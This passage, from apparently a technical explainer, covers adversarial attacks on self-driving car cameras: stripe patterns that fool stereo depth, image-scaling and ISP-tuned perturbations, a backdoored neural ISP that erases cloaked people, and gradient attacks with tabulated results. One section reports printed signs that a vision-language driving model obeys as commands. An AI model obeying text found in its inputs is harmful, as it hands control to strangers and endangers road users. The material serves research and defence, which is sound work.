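The method has some difficulties that a plain printed pattern avoids. The attacker has to aim a laser at a small lens, and hiding a sign throughout a 50-metre approach at 50 km/h would mean keeping the laser on the lens for 3.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker owns the same camera model and either knows which type of network the car uses or can find a patch that transfers to it. They tested common detectors and classifiers, so their 91.9 percent isn't comparable with the 6.67 percent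 from production cars.

### Stripes that shift an obstacle

The patterns described so far were all optimised against a neural network. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple repeating patterns, made without machine learning, can give an attacker fine control over the distance that a pair of cameras measures.

The weakness is the one behind the fence error described earlier, where a repeating pattern gives stereo software several plausible matches. Suppose an obstacle has a true disparity (the offset between its positions in the two images) of 20 pixels and carries vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately black (value 0) and light grey (value 200). The software takes a block four pixels wide from one image, compares it with blocks at different offsets in the other and adds up the differences in brightness. With the same pair of cameras as in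 the fence example, it gets:

| Disparity tried (pixels) | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total difference | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Distance (metres) | 25.7 | 22.8 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 17.1 |

Only one of the three distances that fit perfectly is correct. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample the scene in pixels and how they are calibrated. A simplified case shows how sampling could favour the wrong match. If the true disparity is 20.4 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4.6 pixels, the next match falls at exactly 25. Software that tries only whole numbers finds a perfect match at 25 and an imperfect one at 20, so it calculates a distance of 16.4 metres for an obstacle that is 20.1 metres away.

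Changes in distance disrupt this error less than they disrupt a finely optimised pattern. As the car approaches, the stripe spacing and the disparity grow in proportion, so a given false match stays at the same fraction of the true distance. The earlier fence appeared at 7.5 metres when it was 10 metres away, and at 20 metres the same mismatch would make it appear at 15 metres. But the stripes' alignment with the pixels keeps changing, so the software may jump from one match to another.

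Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. They could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer on one of the cameras, the ZED2. The neural networks had a similar weakness, although Xing and colleagues found that a plain repeating patch hardly changed one network's estimate. The effect probably depends on the network and on the pattern's spacing and size.

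In a driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. An attack lasting half a second, or about 15 frames, triggered emergency braking in a popular automated driving framework. Simulations in CARLA showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. As with false signs, a brief error can be enough to make a car react to something that isn't there.

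In the road test, the attack caused unnecessary braking, which Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, describes as a hazard for vehicles following behind. This is stronger evidence than a wrong depth map, because the error made the car brake. An obstacle that appears too far away could make a car brake late, but the reported road test didn't demonstrate that. The attack applies only to systems that estimate distance by comparing two camera views.

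Rampazzi stresses that the same errors can happen without an attacker, as with the fence, although which of the competing matches is chosen can depend on the camera's pixels and calibration. Existing defences didn't stop the attack. The researchers propose using the similarity scores of competing matches to detect the ambiguity and suppress the false depth. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeating patterns.

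### Signs that a language model obeys

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text and may treat the words on a sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by optimising the wording, colour, size and position of signs. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8 percent of cases on DriveLM, a driving model, and in at least 87 percent in the best tests with a small robotic vehicle. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a sign with the words "Turn left" that led DriveLM to choose that turn although pedestrians were crossing the road. The camera records the sign accurately and the model reads it correctly, but then treats a stranger's text as a command. Because this error doesn't come from camera noise, even in the broad sense of a corrupted image, cleaning the lens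 or removing sensor noise wouldn't prevent it and would make the words easier to read.

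## What preprocessing removes, passes on and amplifies

The argument's second premise is that enough noise survives preprocessing to reach the network. Preprocessing removes a lot of fine random noise, but broad patterns pass through almost unchanged, and some steps amplify noise.

Averaging is a simple example. Suppose software shrinks an image by replacing every block of two by two pixels with its average. If the four pixels have independent errors of typical size *σ*, the average has an error of

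$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sqrt{4\sigma^2}}{4} = \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

Averaging four pixels reduces the noise in the earlier night example from 16 levels to 8. But if an attacker has raised all four pixels by 4 levels, the average is also 4 levels too high, so the pattern stands out more against the reduced noise. If the attacker raised two of the pixels and lowered the other two by the same amount, the changes cancel and the pattern disappears.

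### From raw values to a finished image

The table lists the factors by which simple versions of the main preprocessing steps multiply random noise, a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel, and a change that is constant over a large area.

| Step | Random noise | Fine checkerboard | Constant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White balance, gain of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Demosaicing by averaging neighbours | 0.5 to 1 | Becomes an even tint | 1 |
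| Denoising by 2 by 2 averages | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tone mapping, dark area | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Tone mapping, mid-grey area | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Sharpening | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Compression | Near 0 if weak | Near 0 if weak | About 1 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Adds about 0.3 levels | May vanish if under half a level | May vanish if under half a level |
| Shrinking by 4, averaging | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Shrinking by 4, nearest neighbour | 1 | Becomes an even shift | 1 |

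White balance multiplies the red and blue values to compensate for the colour of the light. Like brightening a night image, this does not change the SNR unless a value reaches the maximum.

Demosaicing changes the texture of the noise as well as its strength. The simplest method estimates green at a red pixel by averaging the four green neighbours, which halves the independent noise. But it also uses each measured value in several estimates, so an error in one red pixel spreads over a three-by-three block of pixels, at half strength beside the original and a quarter strength at the corners. This turns independent grain into small coloured blotches. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) relies on this texture to disguise AI-generated pictures as real photographs.

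Blotches are harder to remove than grain because neighbouring pixels have similar errors. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four pixels leaves 79 percent of the noise, compared with 50 percent if the errors are uncorrelated. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) describes a pipeline that denoises only after demosaicing has spread errors between neighbouring pixels.

Demosaicing can also turn a fine pattern, such as the checkerboard, into a broad one. In the Bayer layout, green filters cover every other pixel, like the black squares of a chessboard. If a checkerboard in the raw data raises the values of the green pixels and lowers the rest, demosaicing produces an even green tint that later smoothing can't remove. Fine stripes in the scene can cause similar false patterns, called moiré, when they interact with the pixel grid. In their survey, Kühr and colleagues list an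 attack that uses moiré to disrupt object classification as high-risk.

Real denoising filters are more selective than a plain average. A bilateral filter, for example, mainly averages neighbouring pixels with similar values, so it preserves strong edges, including those in a crafted attack pattern. But it may blur away a dark coat against a slightly darker wall, because the contrast between them can be as small as the noise.

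Sharpening partly undoes the denoising. A common method subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds the difference back. With a three-by-three blur at full strength, this nearly doubles noise that is independent between pixels but doesn't change uniform areas.

### Tone mapping and shadows

A typical tone curve is

$$y = x^{1/2.2}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{1}{2.2}\,x^{1/2.2-1}$$

where *x* is the raw brightness and *y* the finished brightness, both from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The slope is the factor by which the curve multiplies a small difference. It is 5.6 at *x* = 0.01 and 0.66 at *x* = 0.5, so an error of the same size in the raw data ends up more than eight times larger in deep shadow than in a mid-grey area.

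Read noise is equally strong at every brightness, so the curve leaves it stronger in the shadows. Shot noise is weaker in dark areas to begin with, so it comes out nearly even. In a pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons, shot noise is 10 electrons at *x* = 0.01 and 71 at *x* = 0.5, which the curve turns into 1.4 and 1.2 levels.

An attacker who can alter the raw data therefore has more effect by changing dark areas. A printed pattern doesn't have this advantage because it only reflects the available light. If the ink varies the brightness by 10 percent, the finished image varies by 8.5 levels in the mid-grey area and by 1.4 in the shadow, where the variation is no larger than the shot noise.

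### Compression and rounding

JPEG compression divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. With a step of 20, a strength of 8 becomes 0 and a strength of 12 becomes 20. So faint grain mostly disappears, but a crafted pattern just strong enough to round up comes out stronger.

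Raw data usually has a higher bit depth than the finished image. Rounding to 8 bits adds an error of at most half a level, typically 0.29, which is negligible beside 16 levels of night-time noise. Rounding can erase a crafted change of 0.3 levels in a perfectly smooth area, but in a noisy area the change survives on average because it pushes some of the fluctuating values to the next level.

Tone mapping before rounding puts a shadow at *x* = 0.01 at level 31. Rounding first would put it at level 2 or 3 and permanently remove most of its detail.

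### Image-scaling attacks

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the quickest way to shrink an image to the network's input size, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Shrinking by 4 in each direction keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who can edit the full-size image can replace the whole image the network receives by changing only those pixels, about 6 percent of the total, and a person looking at the full-size image may notice nothing.

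*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this attack. The attack made commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu and others misclassify images, even though the researchers didn't know which scaling method or image size the services used.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to the number of pixels that a scaling method takes into account. If it uses a window *k* pixels wide for each output pixel and shrinks the image by a factor of *β*, the share of pixels that matter is at most

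$$r \le \left(\frac{k}{\beta}\right)^2$$

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries, *k* is 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic. An 8-megapixel car camera might produce images 3,840 pixels wide for a network that takes images 640 pixels wide, so *β* is 6. Nearest-neighbour scaling then uses one pixel in 36, and bilinear scaling uses at most one in 9. If the software halves the image's width and height, bilinear scaling uses every pixel, so the attacker can't hide the changes among unused pixels.

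In a study with 36 participants, most missed the manipulation when the images were shrunk more than fivefold with OpenCV or TensorFlow. Participants always spotted it in images made to fool the bilinear and bicubic methods of a third library, Pillow, which widens its window as the shrinkage increases. Area scaling, which averages every pixel, also gives strong protection, although traces of the attack can remain and sometimes still cause a wrong classification. Quiring and colleagues therefore developed a filter that rebuilds the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before scaling. Scaling, unlike a neural network, is simple enough to analyse completely, so they could design a defence against every variant of the attack.

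On the road, the attacker's main obstacle is aligning the altered pixels exactly with the ones the software keeps, because a printed sign moves across the image as the car approaches. The attack therefore requires access to the image data or to the pictures used for training. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said in a 2020 TU Braunschweig statement that no real attacks had been reported. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes ways to find altered pictures in image collections, which would help a company that buys training data.

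Li and Chen applied the attack to the raw data by calculating changes that survive the ISP and produce a different picture when the image is shrunk. The ISP therefore cannot be assumed to clean up tampered data, but the attacker still needs access to the data between the sensor and the ISP.

Nearest-neighbour scaling can also cause errors without an attacker. A pole 5 centimetres wide and 35 metres away is about 2 pixels wide in the example camera's image. Shrinking the image by a factor of 4 keeps only every fourth column, so the pole has a 50 percent chance of vanishing, and it may appear and disappear as the car moves.

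### Attacks tuned to one ISP

Because ISPs differ, the same raw image can produce an error in one car and not in another. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that an attacker can exploit this. They displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor, captured them with a camera and added perturbations to the raw data. They then ran the data through four ISPs and fed the results to an image classifier. Two of the ISPs were hardware chips, one was a program that only performed demosaicing, and one was a program that added a bilateral filter.

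The hardware ISPs were black boxes, so Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each one and used these networks to calculate the attacks. A general imitation produced images that looked right but wasn't accurate enough, so they had to refine it using slightly altered versions of the images they wanted to attack.

An ordinary attack optimised for one ISP produced the intended wrong label in 94 to 98 percent of cases on that ISP, and usually caused errors in 15 to 40 percent of cases on the others. When Phan and colleagues also required the attack not to change the results on the other ISPs, it still succeeded in 92 to 98 percent of cases on the chosen ISP and caused errors in less than 5 percent on any other. Compared with the originals, all the finished images showed visible traces of the perturbation, but most of these traces did not change the classifier's label.

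A similar attack on the optics needed no access to the raw data. Phan and colleagues altered the picture on the monitor so that the classifier made an error with one lens but not with another, using the same ISP for both. The attack worked in about 90 percent of cases through the targeted lens, and the classifier made errors in under 10 percent through the other. They had to make the perturbation stronger because part of it was lost during capture. Attacking through a monitor directly in front of a fixed camera is much easier than attacking through a street scene, and these experiments tested a classifier for everyday objects, not a driving system. But they show that investigators who photograph a suspicious sign with a different camera could miss the effect.

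Differences between pictures of the same scene also limit an attack. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared consecutive pictures from a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. In one comparison, 72 percent of the pixel values differed, by up to 96 levels. A pattern optimised on a single digital image may fail under such variation, so the researchers optimised theirs by projecting it onto the real object and photographing the result.

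Research on this part of the car is sparse. Only five of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed concerned the ISP or image scaling. Kühr and colleagues rated the four that described attacks as medium risk. The effects could be major, but the attacks required expertise and either close range or prior access to the car's software.

### Why smoothing and compression failed as defences

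Researchers proposed compression and smoothing as defences against adversarial perturbations because both remove fine patterns, and they seemed to work well at first. A white-box attack decides which way to change each pixel by calculating how a tiny change would affect the network's output. Compression includes a rounding step, and a tiny change before rounding usually has no effect on the result. The calculation therefore doesn't show which way to change the pixels, and the attack fails even if there are patterns that would fool the network.

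Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and showed how to get around it. The attacker runs the real compression to check the result, but uses a smooth approximation of it to calculate how to change the pixels. The attacker can then find patterns coarse or strong enough to survive compression. Xu and colleagues used the same idea in their driving simulator, replacing the printer and camera in the calculation with a simulated rendering of the patch.

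Phan and colleagues tested attacks on an ISP with and without a bilateral filter, which smooths the image. Attacks designed for the ISP without the filter caused errors in only 40 percent of cases once it was added. Attacks designed with the filter in place succeeded in 97 percent of cases. They also caused errors in 94 percent of cases without the filter, so an attacker who allowed for it lost little effectiveness when it was absent.

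Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence for printed patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They used two cameras and four phones to photograph people with patches meant to hide them from a detector, taking 20 pictures per patch with each device.

| Patch | Success across the six devices | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 0–35% | 18% |
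| T-SEA (2023) | 0–5% | 1% |
| New patch, no simulated ISP | 55–85% | 70% |
| New patch, simulated ISP | 50–80% | 68% |
| New patch, simulated ISP with the least favourable settings | 90–100% | 96% |

The older patches did badly, but the new one succeeded 70 percent of the time even when it was optimised without a simulated ISP, so camera processing can't explain the whole difference. Adding a simulated ISP to the optimisation did not help by itself. The patch became reliable only when a second optimisation kept searching for the ISP settings that weakened it most, while the first adjusted the patch to work under those settings.

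In digital tests, Wei and colleagues applied four ISP settings to eight kinds of patch, and the attack success rate rose in 31 of the 32 combinations. This doesn't clearly support their description of the ISP as a natural defender that weakens attacks. For AdvPatch, one setting raised the success rate from 20 to 38 percent. A patch of random noise also became more effective, from 7 to 15 percent, so some settings probably just made people harder to detect.

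Smoothing and compression still help against random noise and against attackers who don't plan for them, and may be one reason the production cars tested in 2024 resisted most published sign attacks. They are not a reliable defence against someone who owns the same model of camera and can practise on it.

### Tampering with the ISP itself

Some newer ISPs use neural networks to remove noise, rain or haze. A malicious supplier could use such a network to hide objects without altering the perception module. In *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained networks that clean images normally, but if someone is wearing a cloak with a particular repeating pattern, the networks replace that person with a plausible background.

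The researchers tested the method on 960 video frames of a cloaked person walking through real scenes. A current detector found the person in 95 percent of the original frames and in none after the two best versions had processed them. In a survey of 89 people, the altered pictures deceived 73 percent. Image quality in ordinary use fell by about 2 percent on a standard measure, so a routine quality check would probably not reveal the tampering. A smaller version of the trigger, a patch stuck on a stop sign, made the whole sign disappear.

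The attacker must control the ISP's training or at least some of its training data. The tests didn't involve a moving car. Lidar would still detect the person, but a camera-only system would receive a clean, sharp picture of an empty street, and neither a better detector nor a check for blurred images would help.

### Feeding the network raw data

One way to avoid the ISP's errors is to skip most of it. *FreqAdapt* argues that a chain of separately designed steps accumulates errors and discards information that a network could use. A large neural network can replace the ISP, but *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) notes that such networks often require too much computation for practical use. *RAW-Adapter* instead adapts networks already trained on finished images so that they can work with raw ones.

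The possible benefit of skipping the ISP depends on how much it compresses the brightness range. Two bright surfaces that fill a 10,000-electron pixel to 90 and 95 percent differ by 500 electrons in the raw data, which is 5.3 times the noise. After the tone curve above and rounding to 8 bits, they differ by 6 levels, or 5.0 times the noise, so skipping the ISP would gain almost nothing in this case.

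An HDR sensor can cover a brightness range of a million to one. If an ISP divides 256 levels equally among the doublings of brightness in that range, each doubling gets about 13 levels, and two surfaces that differ in brightness by about 5% end up only one level apart. Many ISPs reduce this loss by using different tone curves in different parts of the picture. Giving the network raw data could also help a good deal, but the network would then have to cope with noise that the ISP would otherwise have removed.

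Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA was investigating crashes involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driving system. In March 2026 it still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the photon-counting update or which vehicles had it.

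In physics, photon counting usually means registering photons one at a time, which requires a special sensor. Tesla may only mean that it reportedly uses raw sensor values, which rise with the number of photons. Using raw values would help when the sensor has recorded two different brightness levels but the ISP has turned both white. An earnings call is weak evidence that this removes glare degradation altogether, and there are physical reasons to doubt that it could.

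Glare that scatters inside the lens adds light to the image area around the sun. Suppose a pedestrian's coat gives 1,000 electrons per pixel and the wall behind gives 800. The difference of 200 is 6.3 times the coat's shot noise. If glare adds 8,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 200, but the shot noise rises from 32 electrons to 95, so the difference is only 2.1 times the noise. Software can subtract the average glare but not its random variation. A network can recover some of the loss by combining many pixels, as it does at night.

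If the glare is strong enough to fill the pixels, even that option disappears. A pixel's output is

$$v = \min(N,\, N_{\max})$$

where *N* is the number of electrons the light would release and *N*<sub>max</sub> is the pixel's capacity. With a capacity of 10,000, a coat that would give 30,000 electrons and a wall that would give 50,000 both produce 10,000. The raw values are identical, so no software can calculate which pixel was the coat. It can guess from neighbouring pixels or earlier frames, but a pedestrian who has just stepped into the glare may not appear in either. To measure the difference, the camera needs a shorter exposure, a less sensitive photodiode or a second view from an angle where the sun doesn't reach the lens.

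## Why a small change in the image can alter what the network reports

A perception network is a long calculation that turns pixel values into numbers, such as the confidence that a box contains a pedestrian. The argument's third premise is that noise reaching the network changes those numbers enough to change what the network reports. How much noise that takes depends heavily on how the noise is arranged across the pixels, so two equally faint changes can have very different effects.

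### A score that adds up pixels

The simplest possible detector multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

It reports a pedestrian if the score *s* exceeds a threshold. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may change each value by at most *e*. The best choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

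$$|\Delta s_{\text{crafted}}| = e \sum_i |w_i|$$

Random noise of the same size raises or lowers each value by *e* with equal probability, so most of the pushes cancel. The average change is zero, and the typical change is

$$|\Delta s_{\text{random}}| \approx e \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the crafted change is √*n* times as effective as the random one, where *n* is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, so the ratio is about 1,100. To match a crafted change of one level, random noise would need swings of about 1,100 levels, but an 8-bit value has only 256.

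The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. It is about 880 if the weights follow a bell curve, and about 110 if 99 percent of them are zero and the rest are equal.

The calculation also assumes that noise is independent between pixels, as shot noise is. Fog and glare change neighbouring pixels together, so the effects of those changes may not cancel out, and mud can hide the pedestrian completely. The ratio therefore applies to sensor noise but not to most other degradation.

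Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. The model normally misclassified 1.6 percent of the digits. When they made every pixel brighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, whichever was more harmful, it misclassified 99 percent, although a person could still read the digits.

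### From a linear score to a deep network

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but for small changes it often behaves roughly like one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is partly deliberate, because designers choose nearly linear building blocks that are easy to train. The gradient takes over the role of the weights. It lists how much a tiny increase in each pixel value would raise the loss *J*, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the full permitted amount, in whichever direction raises the loss:

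$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's learned weights, *y* for the correct answer and *ε* for the L-infinity limit on each value.

The gradient describes the network only near the original image, so a single large step may overshoot. An iterated version, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues, takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

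$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta_k + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x + \delta_k, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here *δₖ* is the total change so far, *α* is the step size, and Π<sub>ε</sub> trims any value that has moved beyond the limit. Researchers usually call this method projected gradient descent. Both methods are white-box attacks.

Deep networks share the linear score's main weakness, which is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. But the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the change. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment on a large set of labelled photographs in which the one-step method caused errors on 63 to 69 percent of images, whether the limit on the change was 2 levels or 32. A linear score would have moved 16 times as far at the higher limit as at the lower one.

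*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks respond less linearly along the direction the attack chooses than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The weighted sum is still a good way to understand why crafted changes disrupt a network more than random ones, but it can't predict how much a given change will disrupt a real network.

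### What errors in random noise imply about attacks

Sensor noise and attacks can both cause errors for the same geometric reason. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. An image that the network classifies correctly has a boundary somewhere near it, beyond which the network gives a wrong answer. An attacker moves the image directly toward the nearest part of that boundary, while random noise moves it in an arbitrary direction.

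Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger random noise must be than a crafted change to alter the network's output. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If the boundary between outputs is nearly flat, random noise must be about √*d* times as large as the smallest crafted change, where *d* is the number of pixel values. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and rounding errors.

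The 2016 paper also has a formula for attackers who can adjust only *m* randomly chosen patterns but can choose the best mixture of them. Their change has to be about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the shortest one that would work with full control of the image. For the 640 by 640 image, an attacker with 100 patterns would need a change about 110 times as long, which is a tenth of the length needed with random noise. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image classifiers, and its average error was at most 10 percent, even when the attacker controlled only one dimension in 100. In one demonstration, they changed a picture using only mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The classifier called the picture a pineapple, even though the words were too faint to see.

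A lens scratch or a timed light gives something closer to partial control. But the streaks and stripes they cause aren't random patterns, so they may do more or less damage than the formula predicts.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reason in the opposite direction. They start from how often a classifier fails in random noise and work out how close the nearest error must be. For a flat boundary the distance is

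$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where *x₀* is the clean image, *E* the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, *σ* the typical noise in each pixel value and *μ* the error rate in that noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and for 1 percent it gives −2.33. In their example, a classifier for small images with 3,072 values fails 1 percent of the time when *σ* is 0.1 of the brightness range. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, although a typical noisy image is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far.

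If a linear detector with equal weights misses the pedestrian in 1 percent of night images like the earlier one, with 16 levels of noise, an attacker could cause the same miss by changing about 3 percent of the values in the noise-free image by one level each. If engineers make such misses 10,000 times rarer, or one in a million noisy images, the distance to the nearest error only about doubles, from 2.33*σ* to 4.75*σ*, and the attacker has to change about 7 percent of the values.

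This argument assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent between pixels, leaves the correct answer unchanged, and causes at least some errors. For clean images, it also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. Ford and colleagues tested this on several classifiers and found that most images were close to what a flat boundary predicts, though individual cases varied. One network labelled 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a different search found an error with a different wrong label only 0.024 away.

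For images with added Gaussian noise, a theorem limits the distance to an error without assuming that the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications is flat. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a classifier gets a fraction *μ* < ½ of the noisy images wrong, at least half of those images are guaranteed to lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds for any classifier. Every camera image contains some noise, so the result may be more relevant to cars than it sounds, but the noise left by a camera's image signal processor (ISP) is neither Gaussian nor independent between pixels.

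The link is much weaker for degradation that isn't random noise. Training a classifier on attacked images made it more reliable on noisy images but cut its accuracy on severely washed-out ones from 85 to 55 percent. Ford and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on very noisy images fell from 57 to 10 percent when the same images were saved as JPEGs, although the compression was hard to see. Even without an attacker, a network's accuracy under one kind of noise is therefore an unreliable predictor of its accuracy under another.

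### What the error looks like

The network reports only objects whose confidence score reaches a threshold, so a small change in a score can add or remove an object. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian whose confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.48 is no longer reported. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured how the threshold affects physical attacks against current detectors. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack's success rate against YOLO11s, a recent version of YOLO, from 67 to 84 percent. For one detector that looks for objects named in text, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the success rate from under 5 to 81 percent. A low threshold makes objects harder to hide but generally allows more false detections.

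Researchers study missed objects more than any other error. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), digitally added patches made the boxes around people vanish, and average precision for one detector fell to 7 percent. In the reverse error, the network reports an object where there is none because its confidence rises above the threshold. The network can also keep the box but give it the wrong label, for example by classifying a pedestrian as a stationary object. The planning software may then predict that the pedestrian will not move.

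A displaced box can be harder to notice than a missing one because the object is still on the list. Some systems estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. If the example camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, the feet of the pedestrian at 35 metres appear 55 pixels below the horizon. Moving the bottom of the box up by 5 pixels increases the estimate to 38.5 metres. Moving the whole box 20 pixels sideways shifts the pedestrian's estimated position half a metre to one side.

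Lane-detection software usually labels the pixels that belong to a lane line and fits a curve through them, so a few false pixels can bend the curve. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists this kind of pixel labelling among the tasks that attacks can disrupt. If the reported lane is off by 2 degrees and the car follows it at 50 km/h, the car is half a metre off course after one second.

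Errors in estimated depth can also make an object disappear. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes how light projected onto an object made parts of it disappear from a single-camera network's reconstruction of the scene. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed texture that gives an object the same apparent depth as its background. The texture caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

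### How much accuracy networks lose

Crafted changes still affect modern detectors much more than random ones do. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked detection transformers, which use attention to relate different parts of an image. Their attack searches for pixel changes that scramble the attention, without considering the final boxes. They tested it on 5,000 everyday photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels, and scored detection by mean average precision, out of 100.

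| Detector | Clean images | Random change | Crafted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 |
| DINO | 56.8 | 56.2 | 1.44 |

Random changes to the image lowered the detectors' scores by at most 2.2 points, while crafted changes left the detectors almost useless. Larger models had limited protection, and the score of a version of DINO with over a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

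An attacker without access to the network does worse. Changes that Jayasundara and colleagues calculated using DETR cut the score of a closely related version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2 points. But older attacks that other researchers developed on substitute networks left the DINO in the table with 42 to 51 points, even with a limit twice as high. All of these attacks require access to the digital image.

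In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested driving networks that combine pictures from six cameras into a bird's-eye-view map, which shows the surroundings from above. The scores measure how well the vehicles on the map overlap with the real ones, with 100 being a perfect match. Each score for disturbed images is an average over three strengths of disturbance. The crafted changes were limited to 1, 2 and 4 levels, and the random noise had a standard deviation of 10, 20 and 30 percent of the image's brightness range.

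| Model | Clean | One-step attack | Iterated attack | Random noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 21.5 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

BEVFormer's score fell about as much under random noise as under the one-step attack. In an image that uses the full brightness range, the noise settings correspond to roughly 26, 51 and 77 brightness levels, so the noise was about 20 to 25 times as strong as the crafted change. This ratio is far smaller than the linear model's 1,100. One likely reason is that noise this strong hides vehicles. Another is that the score has a lower limit, which conceals how much stronger the attack might be.

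Real cameras can approach the mildest of these noise settings. The hot sensor at night in the earlier example had 30 levels of noise before denoising. Daylight noise is about 1 level, and the results give no reason to expect trouble from random noise that small.

The table is less useful for ranking the disturbances, because LSS scored between 8 and 11 under all ten that Zhuo and colleagues tried, from a brighter picture to missing cameras. Its scores may have been as low as they could go. Zhuo and colleagues also used these scores as the baseline for a defence they were testing.

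### An altered stop sign in fog and glare

Most experiments test attacks and degradation separately. The driving benchmark *Safety2Drive* (2025), for example, puts them in separate categories. On a real road an altered sign may also be wet, badly lit or half hidden in fog, and the two problems could make each other worse.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, examined such combinations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They calculated the distance it needed to stop, in metres, as

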